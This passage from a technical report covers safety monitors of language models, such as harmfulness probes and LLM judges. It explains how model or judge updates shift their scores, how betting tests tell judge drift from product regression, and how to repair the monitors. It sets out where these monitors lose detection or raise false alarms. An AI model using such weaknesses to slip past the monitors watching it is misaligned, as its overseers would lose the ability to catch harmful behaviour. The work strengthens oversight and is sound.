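If the judge hasn't changed, $q-g_i$ averages zero, so the multiplier averages 1 and no betting strategy can make the average wealth grow. The typical wealth shrinks. For example, if each reading multiplies wealth by 1.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, one rise and one fall together multiply it by 0.96, so the typical wealth drops from 1 to 0.13 after 100 readings. The average stays at 1 because a few streams make large gains.

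Large gains must therefore be rare. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 100. If more than 1% of unchanged streams got that far, those streams alone would push the average wealth above 1, which is impossible in a fair game. In general, by Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches $c$ is at most $1/c$. This bound covers any number of readings, so a team can check the wealth after each one without correcting for repeated checks.

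The judge in Li's first dataset scores five qualities, and each quality has two gamblers, so there are ten wealths to watch. For $R$ qualities and an error budget $\alpha$ of 10%, the alarm goes off when any wealth reaches

$$\frac{2R}{\alpha}=\frac{2\times5}{0.10}=100$$

Each wealth has at most a 1% chance of ever getting there by luck, so the ten together have at most a 10% chance.

Now suppose the judge becomes harsher by 0.08. The rescaling halves this to 0.04, so at a bet of 1 each reading multiplies the wealth by 1.04. The number of readings needed is

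$$n=\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 1.04}\approx117$$

or about 590 live items at one reading for every five. This calculation ignores noise, since it treats every reading as exactly 0.04 below the baseline. If the readings have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ around a mean shift of $\delta$, the logarithm of the wealth grows per reading by roughly

$$\lambda\delta-\frac{\lambda^2(\delta^2+\sigma^2)}{2}$$

| Standard deviation of the readings | Growth in log wealth | Readings to reach 100 |
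|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.039 | 117 |
| 0.1 | 0.034 | 135 |
| 0.2 | 0.019 | 240 |

A bet of 1 is about right for the noisiest row but too small for the middle one. Li sets each bet to roughly the mean of the past differences divided by the mean of their squares. For a shift of 0.04, this gives 0.96 when the standard deviation is 0.2 and 3.4 when it is 0.1. The limit reduces the 3.4 to 2, and the wealth then reaches 100 in about 80 readings, compared with 135 for a bet of 1.

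A long quiet period puts the gambler at a disadvantage. If the wealth has dwindled to 0.13 before the judge changes, growth of 4% per reading takes about 52 extra readings to make up the loss. Li's bets shrink when past readings show no change, which limits the damage. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, offer a more direct remedy, which is to top up the wealth to 1 whenever it has fallen lower:

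$$M_n=e_n\cdot\max(M_{n-1},\,1)$$

Topping up weakens the guarantee. Li's test has at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm. With top-ups, false alarms will eventually happen, as they do on a control chart, but with an alarm level of 1,000 the average wait for one is at least 1,000 readings. Topping up may still be the better choice for a hosted judge that stays in service for years, though Li didn't test it.

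### Two alarms in a race

The reference test runs beside a main monitor that tracks the product. In Li's set-up, a cheap judge scores every live item, and a stronger, more expensive one scores a random 30% to correct the cheap judge's errors. The main monitor also works by betting. It keeps a separate wealth for each combination of quality and topic, 30 in the first dataset, and uses each to bet that the average score there has dropped more than 0.05 below its healthy level. The alarm level is 30/0.10, or 300. Splitting the scores by topic was necessary because a version that pooled the topics never detected a mild regression confined to one of them.

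If the strong judge becomes harsher, its scores for live items drop, so the main alarm can go off even when nothing is wrong with the product. The reference alarm should also go off, but perhaps later. Li therefore makes the team wait for a fixed number of live items, the guard window $W$, before attributing the alarm to the product.

| What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither alarm goes off | no change |
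| The reference alarm goes off before the main alarm, or up to $W$ items after it | judge |
| The reference alarm goes off alone | judge |
| The main alarm goes off and no reference alarm follows within $W$ items | system |

Suppose the judge changes at item 300, the main alarm goes off at item 600 and the reference alarm goes off at item 735. A team that waits only 50 items for the reference alarm wrongly blames the product at item 650, while a team with a window of 150 sees the reference alarm in time and correctly blames the judge.

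A wider window delays the verdict on a real regression, but it can't push the rate of false "judge" verdicts above the 10% limit, because that limit already accounts for false verdicts at any moment. When Li widened the window from 50 to 300 items, the verdicts were identical on streams where nothing changed or only the product got worse.

### Results on two datasets

Li tested the method on 1,498 assistant answers from HelpSteer2 and 1,498 summaries from TL;DR, both with human ratings. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items with a change after item 300, and each condition had 60 runs with different draws of items. The original strong judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro.

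In one experiment, the strong judge was replaced with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a newer but smaller model. It was more lenient than the judge it replaced on all four TL;DR qualities and on four of the five in HelpSteer2, by 0.02 to 0.07. The table gives the number of runs, out of 60, in which the method detected the change and attributed it to the judge.

| Reference cases | Frequency of readings | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
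|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | every 20th item | 4 | 4 |
| 150 | every 8th item | 37 | 23 |
| 200 | every 5th item | 60 | 50 |

Detecting a shift this small takes many readings. Even with the largest set, the median delay was about 500 items on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR. Two of the 60 HelpSteer2 alarms were probably false alarms raised before the change, because Li's comparison with other detectors gives a detection rate of 97% and seems to count only alarms after the change.

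The method never identified the product as the cause in these runs, but this is weak evidence that it can identify causes correctly. The main monitor detects only falling scores, so a more lenient judge can't trigger it.

For the most important test, Li kept Gemini 3.1 Pro but made it harsher with a prompt that told it to reserve top marks for flawless work and to pick the lower score when unsure between two. On HelpSteer2, the average score fell by 0.04 to 0.15 for four qualities and rose slightly for verbosity. On TL;DR, it fell by 0.10 to 0.23. The judge changed in every run, and in half of them the product also got worse. The table shows how many runs out of 60 ended in the verdict "judge".

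| Guard window | HelpSteer2, judge only | HelpSteer2, both changed | TL;DR, judge only | TL;DR, both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 50 | 41 | 57 | 58 |
| 150 items | 52 | 50 | 59 | 60 |
| 300 items | 57 | 53 | 60 | 60 |

With the widest window, the method gave the intended verdict in 110 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and in all 120 on TL;DR. (Li's abstract gives the TL;DR result as 240 of 240, but the two conditions contain only 120 runs.) The method did better on TL;DR because scores fell further, so the reference wealth grew faster. The median delay was 205 items on TL;DR and 370 on HelpSteer2. For the largest HelpSteer2 shift, 0.152, the noise-free formula gives a delay of 63 readings at a bet of 1, or about 315 items, which is reasonably close to the observed median.

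With too few reference readings, the method usually misidentifies what changed. Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and used 50 reference cases, with a reading at every 20th item and a window of 50. The main alarm went off roughly 300 items before the reference alarm could, and the method attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR, although only the judge had changed. With 200 cases and a reading at every fifth item, these wrong attributions fell to 0 and 5.

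Improving only the main monitor also increases this error, because a more powerful monitor detects the judge's harsher scores sooner. With the strict prompt and a 50-item window on HelpSteer2, the share of runs that wrongly attributed the change to the product rose from 3% with the least powerful main monitor to 33% with the most powerful. A team that adds more live scoring therefore also needs to add reference readings or wait longer.

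The main configuration cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item, not counting the human labels. A cheaper configuration cost 21% as much but missed most of the product regressions. When only the product got worse, the main configuration gave the verdict "system" in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. On each dataset, it wrongly reported a changed judge in two of those 60 runs and in two of the 60 runs where nothing had changed.

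Li also tried Page-Hinkley, a detector related to the CUSUM chart, after tuning it on 60 unchanged streams to keep false alarms near 10%. It raised false alarms in 8% of unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 3% of unchanged TL;DR streams, but it detected the lenient judge in only 8% and 40% of runs, respectively. The betting test detected it in 97% and 83%, with false alarms in 3%. So tuning can fix the z-test's main fault, but in this comparison it removed most of the ability to detect a small change.

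### Regressions behind a "judge" verdict

The figure of 110 out of 120 includes 53 runs in which the product had got worse. Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict there, since scores from a changed judge can't support a conclusion about the product. But the regression is still real, and a team could miss it by taking the verdict to mean that the product is fine. The rule also gives priority to any earlier reference alarm, however old. If the judge changes in March and the product breaks in June, the verdict in June is still "judge" unless the team has set a new baseline and restarted both tests.

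A team can detect a regression even after its judge has changed by having the current judge score answers from both the old and new products. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a betting test for this kind of comparison. The test sends each prompt to an old and a new model, scores both answers with the same scorer, and bets that the two sets of scores differ. If the models are the same, a change in the scorer affects both sets equally and gives the bets no advantage.

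They tested it on models whose safety training they had removed, using toxicity scores from Perspective. For Llama 3 8B, it detected even the least altered versions in almost 80% of trials of 2,000 samples each, and raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of trials on unchanged models. The comparison requires access to the old model or its stored answers. It also fails if the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, as the newer Mistral-Small did with research proposals.

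Richter and colleagues add a tolerance, which Li's reference test lacks. They divide the multiplier for each prompt by $e^{\epsilon}$, so the wealth is expected to grow only if the difference exceeds a chosen amount. Without a tolerance, any lasting difference will eventually set off the alarm. If a judge becomes harsher by 0.01 and the readings have a standard deviation of 0.2, the wealth reaches 100 after about 15,000 readings. A large service could collect that many in a day, so its team could get alarms about changes too small to matter.

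### Other limits of the method

The verdict "system" also covers more than changes to the product. Li's definition of system drift includes any change in the live items, so the main alarm may go off because users have started asking harder questions. Testing each topic separately helps when only the mix of topics changes, but not when the questions within a topic become harder. The verdict means that the reference set showed no sign of a changed judge in time, and the team still has to find out whether the product is at fault.

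The reference test tracks averages, so it can miss a change in a judge's criteria. Zhang and Yang conclude that a new version's criteria and its overall scoring level can change independently. If the criteria change but the average stays level, Li's wealths might never grow, even though many verdicts would be different. Separate gamblers for good and bad reference cases would detect some of these changes, but would require a higher alarm level. In Li's data, the changed judges gave individual items exactly the same score as before between 26% and 84% of the time, so the averages hide many changes in individual scores.

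The experiments also differ from a live service. Li collected each judge's scores once and replayed them in different orders, so the 60 runs for a condition represent one judge change, not 60. The results show how the method handles random variation in order for one model switch and one new prompt, but not what share of real updates it would catch. A stored score is also identical every time a reference case comes up, whereas a live judge's scores vary from run to run and a hosted judge's may vary from day to day.

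Li also warns that the human scores have to remain a valid standard. Outdated scores can't set off the alarm by themselves, but they can mislead whoever interprets it. If a company rewrites the judge's prompt to fit a new policy, the alarm correctly detects the change, but the new judge is right and the old human scores are wrong. If the team instead relabels the cases and forgets to recalculate the baseline, the gap moves and the alarm can go off even though the judge hasn't changed.

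A team that knows the date of a judge update and can still run the old version doesn't need the race, because it can compare the two versions directly on the same cases. Sunkavalli's essay-marking study covered five version changes, and an ordinary paired test on 20 essays had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four largest. The smallest change was only 19 points out of 1,000, and detecting it reliably took about 100 essays. Score differences for individual essays had a standard deviation of at least 47 points, so an average over 20 essays was uncertain by more than 10 points.

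## Repair: resetting, realigning, rescoring or retraining

Once a team knows that a monitor has changed, it has to choose a repair. The effort a repair takes depends mostly on the data it needs. An easy repair can restore the property the team happens to check and leave another one broken.

| Repair | Data it needs | What it restores | What it can leave broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset a probe's threshold | stored benign prompts | false-positive rate | detection and ranking |
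| Realign activations | unlabelled prompts, run through both models | ranking | false-positive rate |
| Recalibrate a judge's scores | a few dozen cases with scores from both versions | average score, some pass-or-fail decisions | order of cases |
| Rescore past cases | stored cases, many judge calls | one scale for old and new cases | the new judge's own errors |
| Refit or retrain | labelled cases | ranking, if the signal survives | old threshold, comparability with old scores |

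### Resetting the threshold

To reset a threshold, the team runs the stored benign prompts through the updated model and sets a new threshold by applying the original rule to the new scores. The probe stays the same. This takes one pass over the prompts and no new labels, but the team must have kept the text of the prompts, because the new scores can't be worked out from the old ones.

Shire and Kim tested the reset on their nine first-phase cells, where the false-positive rate had risen as high as 15% under the frozen threshold. After the reset, the average rate in every cell was between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Using fresh benign prompts from the same source worked about as well. These results are averages over many random splits. Any single reset is less exact because it depends on about ten high-scoring prompts.

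A reset doesn't always bring back the old detection rate. In one of these nine cells, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts after the reset, down from 39.6% before the update. With the other prompt set, detection fell from 71.3% to 62.6%. In the other seven cells, detection stayed close to its old level or rose. None of the nine had failed open, so it is unclear how much detection a reset would recover after that kind of failure.

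A reset can't be more reliable than the stored prompts it uses. Tsatsos found that a threshold set on one dataset doesn't transfer to another, and advises developers to measure the false-positive rate on their own data.

A team without stored prompts might set the new threshold to flag the same share of live traffic as the old one. In Shire and Kim's tests, this kept the false-positive rate between 0.98 and 1.09 times its target when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5% at the time of the update, the false-positive rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target, and detection on one of the two prompt sets fell to 21–23%. The method keeps the share of flagged traffic constant, so extra harmful prompts push the threshold up when the monitor should be flagging more.

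Another shortcut keeps the threshold and recalculates the means and standard deviations that standardise the probe's input. When these were recalculated from the probe's own training prompts, half of them harmful, the false-positive rate was 1.01 to 1.71 times its target. When they were recalculated from traffic that was 99% benign, it was 5 to 24 times its target, which was worse than doing nothing in eight of the nine cells. The original means lay halfway between harmful and benign prompts, but means from ordinary traffic lie in the middle of the benign prompts. Using them raises a typical benign prompt's score from well below the midpoint to near it, and so closer to the threshold.

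### Mapping new activations to old coordinates

Realignment leaves the probe and its threshold alone and changes what the probe reads. The team runs a set of unlabelled prompts through both the old and the new model, which gives a pair of activation vectors for each prompt. It then looks for the matrix $A$ that best turns the new vectors into the old ones, by minimising

$$\sum_i\lVert\phi_{\text{old}}(x_i)-A\,\phi_{\text{new}}(x_i)\rVert^2$$

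Ridge regression penalizes large entries in $A$, while the orthogonal Procrustes method restricts $A$ to rotations and reflections. With either method, the old probe then takes $A\phi_{\text{new}}(x)$ as input.

For a linear probe, $w^\top(A\phi)=(A^\top w)^\top\phi$. The team can calculate $A^\top w$ once and use it as the new weight vector, so realignment adds no computation when the monitor runs. Realignment in effect refits the probe without labels, but it needs the old model, or at least its stored activations.

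Duan tested realignment as the least demanding in a series of repairs, followed by score calibration, a small classifier trained on a few labels, and full retraining. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70. Of 216 cells, 105 had not lost enough AUROC to need repair. Realignment repaired the other 111, including 51 for the fragile privacy monitor.

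The success rule is lenient, since a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 would pass at 0.90, but the results were well above the threshold. The privacy probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and the harmfulness probes slightly exceeded their original 0.951. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs made the probes much worse, so the improvement came from the real correspondence between the two models.

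Shire and Kim also found that realigned probes kept their AUROC, but the old threshold often gave the wrong false-positive rate. They tested nine first-phase cells, nine second-phase updates and nine of their own fine-tuned models, and counted a rate as wrong if it was off target by more than a factor of 1.5.

| Map | First phase | Second phase | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 9 of 9 missed | 9 of 9 missed | 9 of 9 missed |
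| Procrustes | 6 of 9 missed | 4 of 9 missed | 3 of 9 missed |

Both findings can hold because they concern different properties of the scores. Suppose benign and harmful scores are normally distributed with means of 0 and 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33. If an imperfect map multiplies every score by 0.85, their order doesn't change, so AUROC stays at 0.983 and the probe is fully restored by Duan's measure. But its operating point is wrong, because the false-positive rate drops from 1% to 0.3% and detection drops from 75% to 60%.

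Calibration normally applies an increasing function to the scores, which can't change AUROC. A test that judges repairs by AUROC would therefore never find that calibration was needed, even if every threshold was off. Duan's report that no cell needed score calibration thus doesn't show that the thresholds still worked. The probes in the two studies were also damaged differently. Duan's 111 probes had lost much of their ranking ability, while none of Shire and Kim's frozen probes was stale by Duan's criteria, so realignment had little ranking ability to restore in their study.

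Ridge regression may have done so badly because it had too little data. Shire and Kim fitted these maps on 1,000 benign prompts, but a model with 4,096 coordinates per activation needs a matrix with almost 17 million entries. When information is missing, ridge regression shrinks its predictions, which would compress the scores of new prompts as in the example, whereas a rotation can't shrink anything. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, though. In a related comparison with maps fitted on more prompts, which method kept the rate closer to its target depended on how strongly the researchers had regularised the probe.

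The obvious remedy is to realign the scores, then reset the threshold on them. The team should use different prompts for the two steps, because the alignment map fits the prompts it was built from better than new ones, so a threshold set on those same prompts would be less accurate on new ones.

Realignment is riskier for a probe meant to track a fact about the model, such as whether the model represents itself as being tested. The map is fitted to reproduce the old activations, so it could remove a real change in the model along with the drift.

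### Probes that read distances to fixed examples

A developer can also build a probe that depends less on the model's coordinates from the start. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos describe each text by its angles to a fixed set of 300 or 600 example texts, which they call anchors. If $h(x)$ is the activation vector for a text and $h(a_i)$ the vector for anchor $i$, the probe's $i$-th input is

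$$r_i(x)=\arccos\frac{h(x)\cdot h(a_i)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert h(a_i)\rVert}$$

In the main version, $h$ joins the activations from all layers into one long vector. The probe's number of inputs depends only on the number of anchors, so the same probe can be used on models with different numbers of layers or different vector lengths. Moving the probe to a new model requires running the anchors through that model once and storing the results, but it doesn't require labels from that model.

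This can work because rotating activations doesn't change the angles between them. Suppose a text has the activation (0.6, 0.8) and two anchors have (1, 0) and (0, 1). The text is at angles of 53° and 37° to the anchors. If an update rotates all activations by 37°, the text moves to (0, 1) and the anchors move to (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). The angles are still 53° and 37°, so the probe gives the same score.

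Bakker and Louizos trained such probes on one model and tested them on others. For each new model, they chose the source probe that transferred best among the models they already had labels for. The table gives the share of above-chance AUROC that the probes kept after transfer, compared with a distance-based probe trained directly on the new model.

| What the probe predicts | Share kept |
|---|---|
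| Which answer the model will choose to a trivia question | 99.1% |
| Which answer is correct | 90.7% |
| Whether the model's mathematical solution will be correct | 88.1% |
| Whether the model's response is unsafe | 85.0% |

For unsafe responses, AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.864 on one dataset and from 0.875 to 0.836 on another. The losses were larger at a strict threshold. On mathematics, the share of correct solutions the probe identified at a 10% false-positive rate fell from 49% to 39%.

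Some transfers failed. On OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred mathematics probe had an AUROC of 0.524, barely above chance, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.787. Transfer also tended to be weak when the new model did poorly at the task. On one trivia test, every probe transferred to Llama-3.2-3B performed near chance. A team therefore needs some labelled cases from the new model to check whether the transfer worked.

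To test updates to the same model, Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests, following Duan's set-up. The table gives each model's loss in AUROC, in hundredths, averaged over four versions of the fine-tuning. The anchors kept their old activations.

| Model | Ordinary probe | Distances, six layers together | Distances, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.0 to 9.8 | 3.3 to 4.2 | 4.0 to 7.4 |
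| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8 to 8.1 | 0.1 to 1.2 | 6.5 to 13.0 |

The six-layer version was clearly the most robust, but the last column suggests that using distances isn't the only reason. On the larger model, distances at a single layer did about as badly as the ordinary probe or worse. Much of the benefit may come from combining layers, so it would be fairer to compare the six-layer version with an ordinary probe on all six layers.

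Re-encoding the anchors after an update didn't reliably help here, although the rotation example implies that it should. For the six-layer probe on the 3B model, re-encoding raised the loss from 3.3 to 5.8 in one setting and from 3.6 to 6.5 in another, and elsewhere it made little difference. Fine-tuning evidently does more than rotate the activations. On this evidence, a team should re-encode the anchors when it moves to a different model and keep the old encodings when it fine-tunes the same one. In both cases it should also check the threshold, because all of these results concern ranking.

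### A 200-call audit for a new judge

A team can't realign a judge, because the judge's score comes from its own weights rather than from a separate probe. The right repair depends on whether the judge's new version has shifted its scale, ranks cases differently or no longer distinguishes them. To find out which, Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls before the new judge scores anything important. The old and new versions score the same small set of clean, flawed and ordinary cases, such as the 48 in Zhang and Yang's reference set. The team then asks three questions in order.

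| Question | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the new judge stopped distinguishing cases? | over half its scores are identical, or the separation between clean and flawed cases is below 0.30 | withhold it |
| Has the order changed? | Kendall's τ between versions is lower than each version's τ with its own second run | rescore past cases or keep the old judge |
| Has only the scale moved? | the versions disagree on more than 10% of pass-or-fail decisions | calibrate |

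The order of the questions matters because calibration can't help a judge that gives every case the same score, or correct the ranking of one that has reordered the cases.

Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds by convention and wrote them down only after seeing most of their data, so the rule's success on the three open-weight updates is weak evidence. Two later pairs of hosted judges provide better evidence because they played no part in setting the thresholds. Each test used 288 calls, three for each case on each version.

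| | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash to V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average | stricter by 0.45 SD | more lenient by 0.42 SD |
| Separation | 3.52 to 3.11 | 1.78 to 2.12 |
| Pass-or-fail disagreement | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Verdict | calibrate | calibrate |

For the GPT pair, the researchers checked the verdict on 220 more proposals. The two versions disagreed on 32.7% of pass-or-fail decisions before calibration and 19.1% after. The researchers did not run this check for the DeepSeek pair, so that pair tests only the diagnosis.

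These tests also left out the middle question, whether the order of the cases had changed. The rule Zhang and Yang fixed in advance used only separation and pass-or-fail disagreement. On the 48 cases, τ between single runs of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 was 0.85, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 for repeated runs of the same version. By the table's threshold, the order had changed and the right action was to rescore. The Qwen update, which Zhang and Yang treat as mostly a change of scale, also meets that threshold.

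The threshold for order is probably too sensitive. If a judge hadn't changed, the three values of τ would differ only by chance, and the between-version value could be the lowest in up to about a third of audits. A team should require a clear margin and repeat the scoring enough times to know how much τ varies.

A small audit is also unreliable when the disagreement rate is near the 10% limit. For the GPT pair, the 12.5% rate came from only six of 48 cases, and smaller samples of the 48 led to the same verdict only about 70% of the time. Zhang and Yang recommend a larger check whenever a result is close to the limit.

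Fewer cases are enough when the judge works well and the result is clear. For the Qwen and Gemma updates, random subsamples of about 24 cases gave the same verdict as the full set at least 94% of the time, as long as each subsample included both clean and flawed cases. The newer Mistral-Small had a separation of 0.24, so close to the limit that it passed on this measure in about half of the resamples. Its share of identical scores was far over the limit and detected the failure more reliably, so the audit checks both measures.

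### What recalibration can fix

Recalibration converts old scores to the new scale with a map $h$. A simple map adds a constant to every old score, which in this example is −1. Isotonic regression is more flexible and finds the non-decreasing step function that best fits the pairs of old and new scores.

| Case | Old judge | Converted score | New judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 5 |
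| C | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| **Average** | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The averages now match exactly, but with a pass mark of 6, A and B pass on the converted scores, while A and C pass on the new judge's scores. No increasing map can fix this, because B's old score was higher than C's and an increasing map preserves that order. A decreasing map would correct the order of B and C, but it would also reverse A and D, which were already in the right order.

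Zhang and Yang prove that, in their model of a judge, no monotone map of the old scores can reproduce the new version's ranking of the cases if the new version weights the criteria in different proportions and the cases are varied enough.

The choice of cases used to fit the map also matters. Zhang and Yang first fitted straight-line maps on 24 audit cases. The Qwen map overshot and left a slightly larger average gap than before. The old Gemma judge had scored all 24 cases between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to estimate a slope, and its map made a small gap more than 13 times as large. Fitted on 80 proposals drawn at random from the larger pool, a typical map removed 81% of the average gap for Qwen and 25% for Gemma.

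Even a good map did little to correct individual scores. In a test with maps fitted on 40 audit cases, the best one reduced Qwen's average error from 0.833 to 0.811 points. For Gemma, every map did worse than leaving the old scores unchanged. Recalibration is therefore suitable for keeping a dashboard's average continuous after a change of scale, but not for estimating how the new judge would have scored a particular conversation.

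### Rescoring past cases

If the new judge ranks cases differently from the old one, the team can rescore the stored cases with the new judge and discard the old scores. This puts all the cases on one scale and needs no labels, only the stored text and enough judge calls. The new scores still reflect the new judge's mistakes and vary from run to run, so cases near a cut-off are worth scoring more than once.

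Rescoring everything may be unnecessary. Zhang and Yang simulated a team that wants the new Qwen judge's top 30% of proposals without rescoring the whole pool. They measured success by F1, which for two selections of equal size is the share they have in common. The old scores alone gave an F1 of 0.78, and recalibrating them raised it to 0.83. Making 80 to 150 calls to the new judge and estimating the remaining scores statistically raised it to 0.90–0.94, close to the result of full rescoring. However, F1 here measures agreement with the new judge, which might itself be wrong.

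To measure trends over time, it is usually enough to rescore a random sample of transcripts from each past month. If scores within a month have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a sample of 400 transcripts gives that month's average to within about 0.15 points at 95% confidence. The team needs to rescore every transcript only if it will act on individual scores, for example to reopen conversations that the old judge had passed.

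### Refitting and retraining on labels

A team can often refit a probe without collecting new labels. Labels that describe the prompts stay valid when the model changes, so the team can run the stored training prompts through the new model and fit the probe again. Refitting a probe that reads the model's responses takes more work, because the new model writes different responses and people may have to label them.

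Refitting a probe can't help if the update erased the signal, and it isn't always worth doing. In Shire and Kim's tests on 16 sets of layers, refitting typically changed AUROC by only 0.002, because the old probes still ranked prompts well and only the threshold was wrong. A refitted probe has a new score scale, so it needs a new threshold anyway.

The team can try rewording a judge's prompt before training the judge. Zhang and Yang's reworded prompt partly repaired the newer Mistral-Small. At the original temperature, separation rose from 0.24 to 0.92, but 65% of the scores were still identical, so the judge would still have failed the audit. At a temperature of zero, separation was 1.64 and exactly half the scores were identical, so the judge would have narrowly passed. If the team chooses a prompt because it passes an audit, it should audit that prompt again on new cases.

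Training the judge itself requires labelled transcripts, preferably recent ones, and can make it fail at something it used to do well, as happened with the specialised judge of chatbots' psychological safety. The team should audit a retrained judge like any other replacement, separately for each kind of harm.

### One update and two monitors

Suppose a company has fine-tuned the model behind its chatbot and wants to release the tuned model on Monday. A probe screens incoming prompts for harmful requests, with a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate. A hosted judge model rates finished conversations for harm from 1 to 10, and a person reviews any that score 6 or more. The judge's provider has just released a new version and will retire the old one in three months. The numbers that follow are invented.

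The team starts with the probe because the model update affects it directly. They run 1,000 stored benign prompts through the new model. The mean probe score has risen from 0 to 0.4 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2, so 54 prompts now reach the threshold instead of 10. The team then scores several hundred labelled harmful prompts. AUROC has fallen by about 0.03, which would not count as a big drop in Duan's benchmark.

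The team first tries a reset, which restores the false-positive rate but leaves detection at 50%, down from 75% before the update. So the team fits a realignment map on several thousand other unlabelled prompts and tests the probe again.

| Set-up | Threshold | False-positive rate | Detection | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2.33 | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
| New model, nothing repaired | 2.33 | 5.4% | 77% | 0.951 |
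| New model, threshold reset | 3.20 | 1% | 50% | 0.951 |
| New model, realigned | 2.33 | 0.5% | 61% | 0.978 |
| New model, realigned and reset | 2.10 | 1% | 70% | 0.978 |

Realignment restores most of the ranking but leaves the false-positive rate at half its target. The team then resets the threshold a second time, using benign prompts that were not used to fit the map. This brings the false-positive rate up to its target and raises detection to 70%. The team checks each category of harm separately and finds that none has lost more than ten points. It decides to release the model with the realigned probe and a threshold of 2.10. It also plans to refit the probe on its stored training prompts the following week to try to recover the last five points.

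For the judge, the team picks 48 stored transcripts, including some that are clearly harmful and some that are clearly harmless, and has both versions score each one twice, for 192 calls. The new version's most common score accounts for 22% of its ratings and its separation is 2.6, so there is no reason to withhold it. The average score has hardly changed, but τ between the versions is 0.55, far below the 0.78 and 0.80 between each version's own two runs. The versions also differ on whether nine of the 48 transcripts need human review. Calibration won't be enough, because the order of the transcripts has changed.

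The audit doesn't show which judge is right. The team keeps the old judge for Monday's release, so a change in the first week's scores can't come from a new judge. The team also runs the new version on a random sample of 320 conversations. The two judges disagree about 60 of them, and reviewers who don't know which judge gave which score side with the new version on 42 and the old one on 18. A split that uneven would be very unlikely if the two were equally good. The team decides to switch, rescores a sample from each of the past six months with the new judge, and starts a new baseline for the dashboard on the day of the switch.
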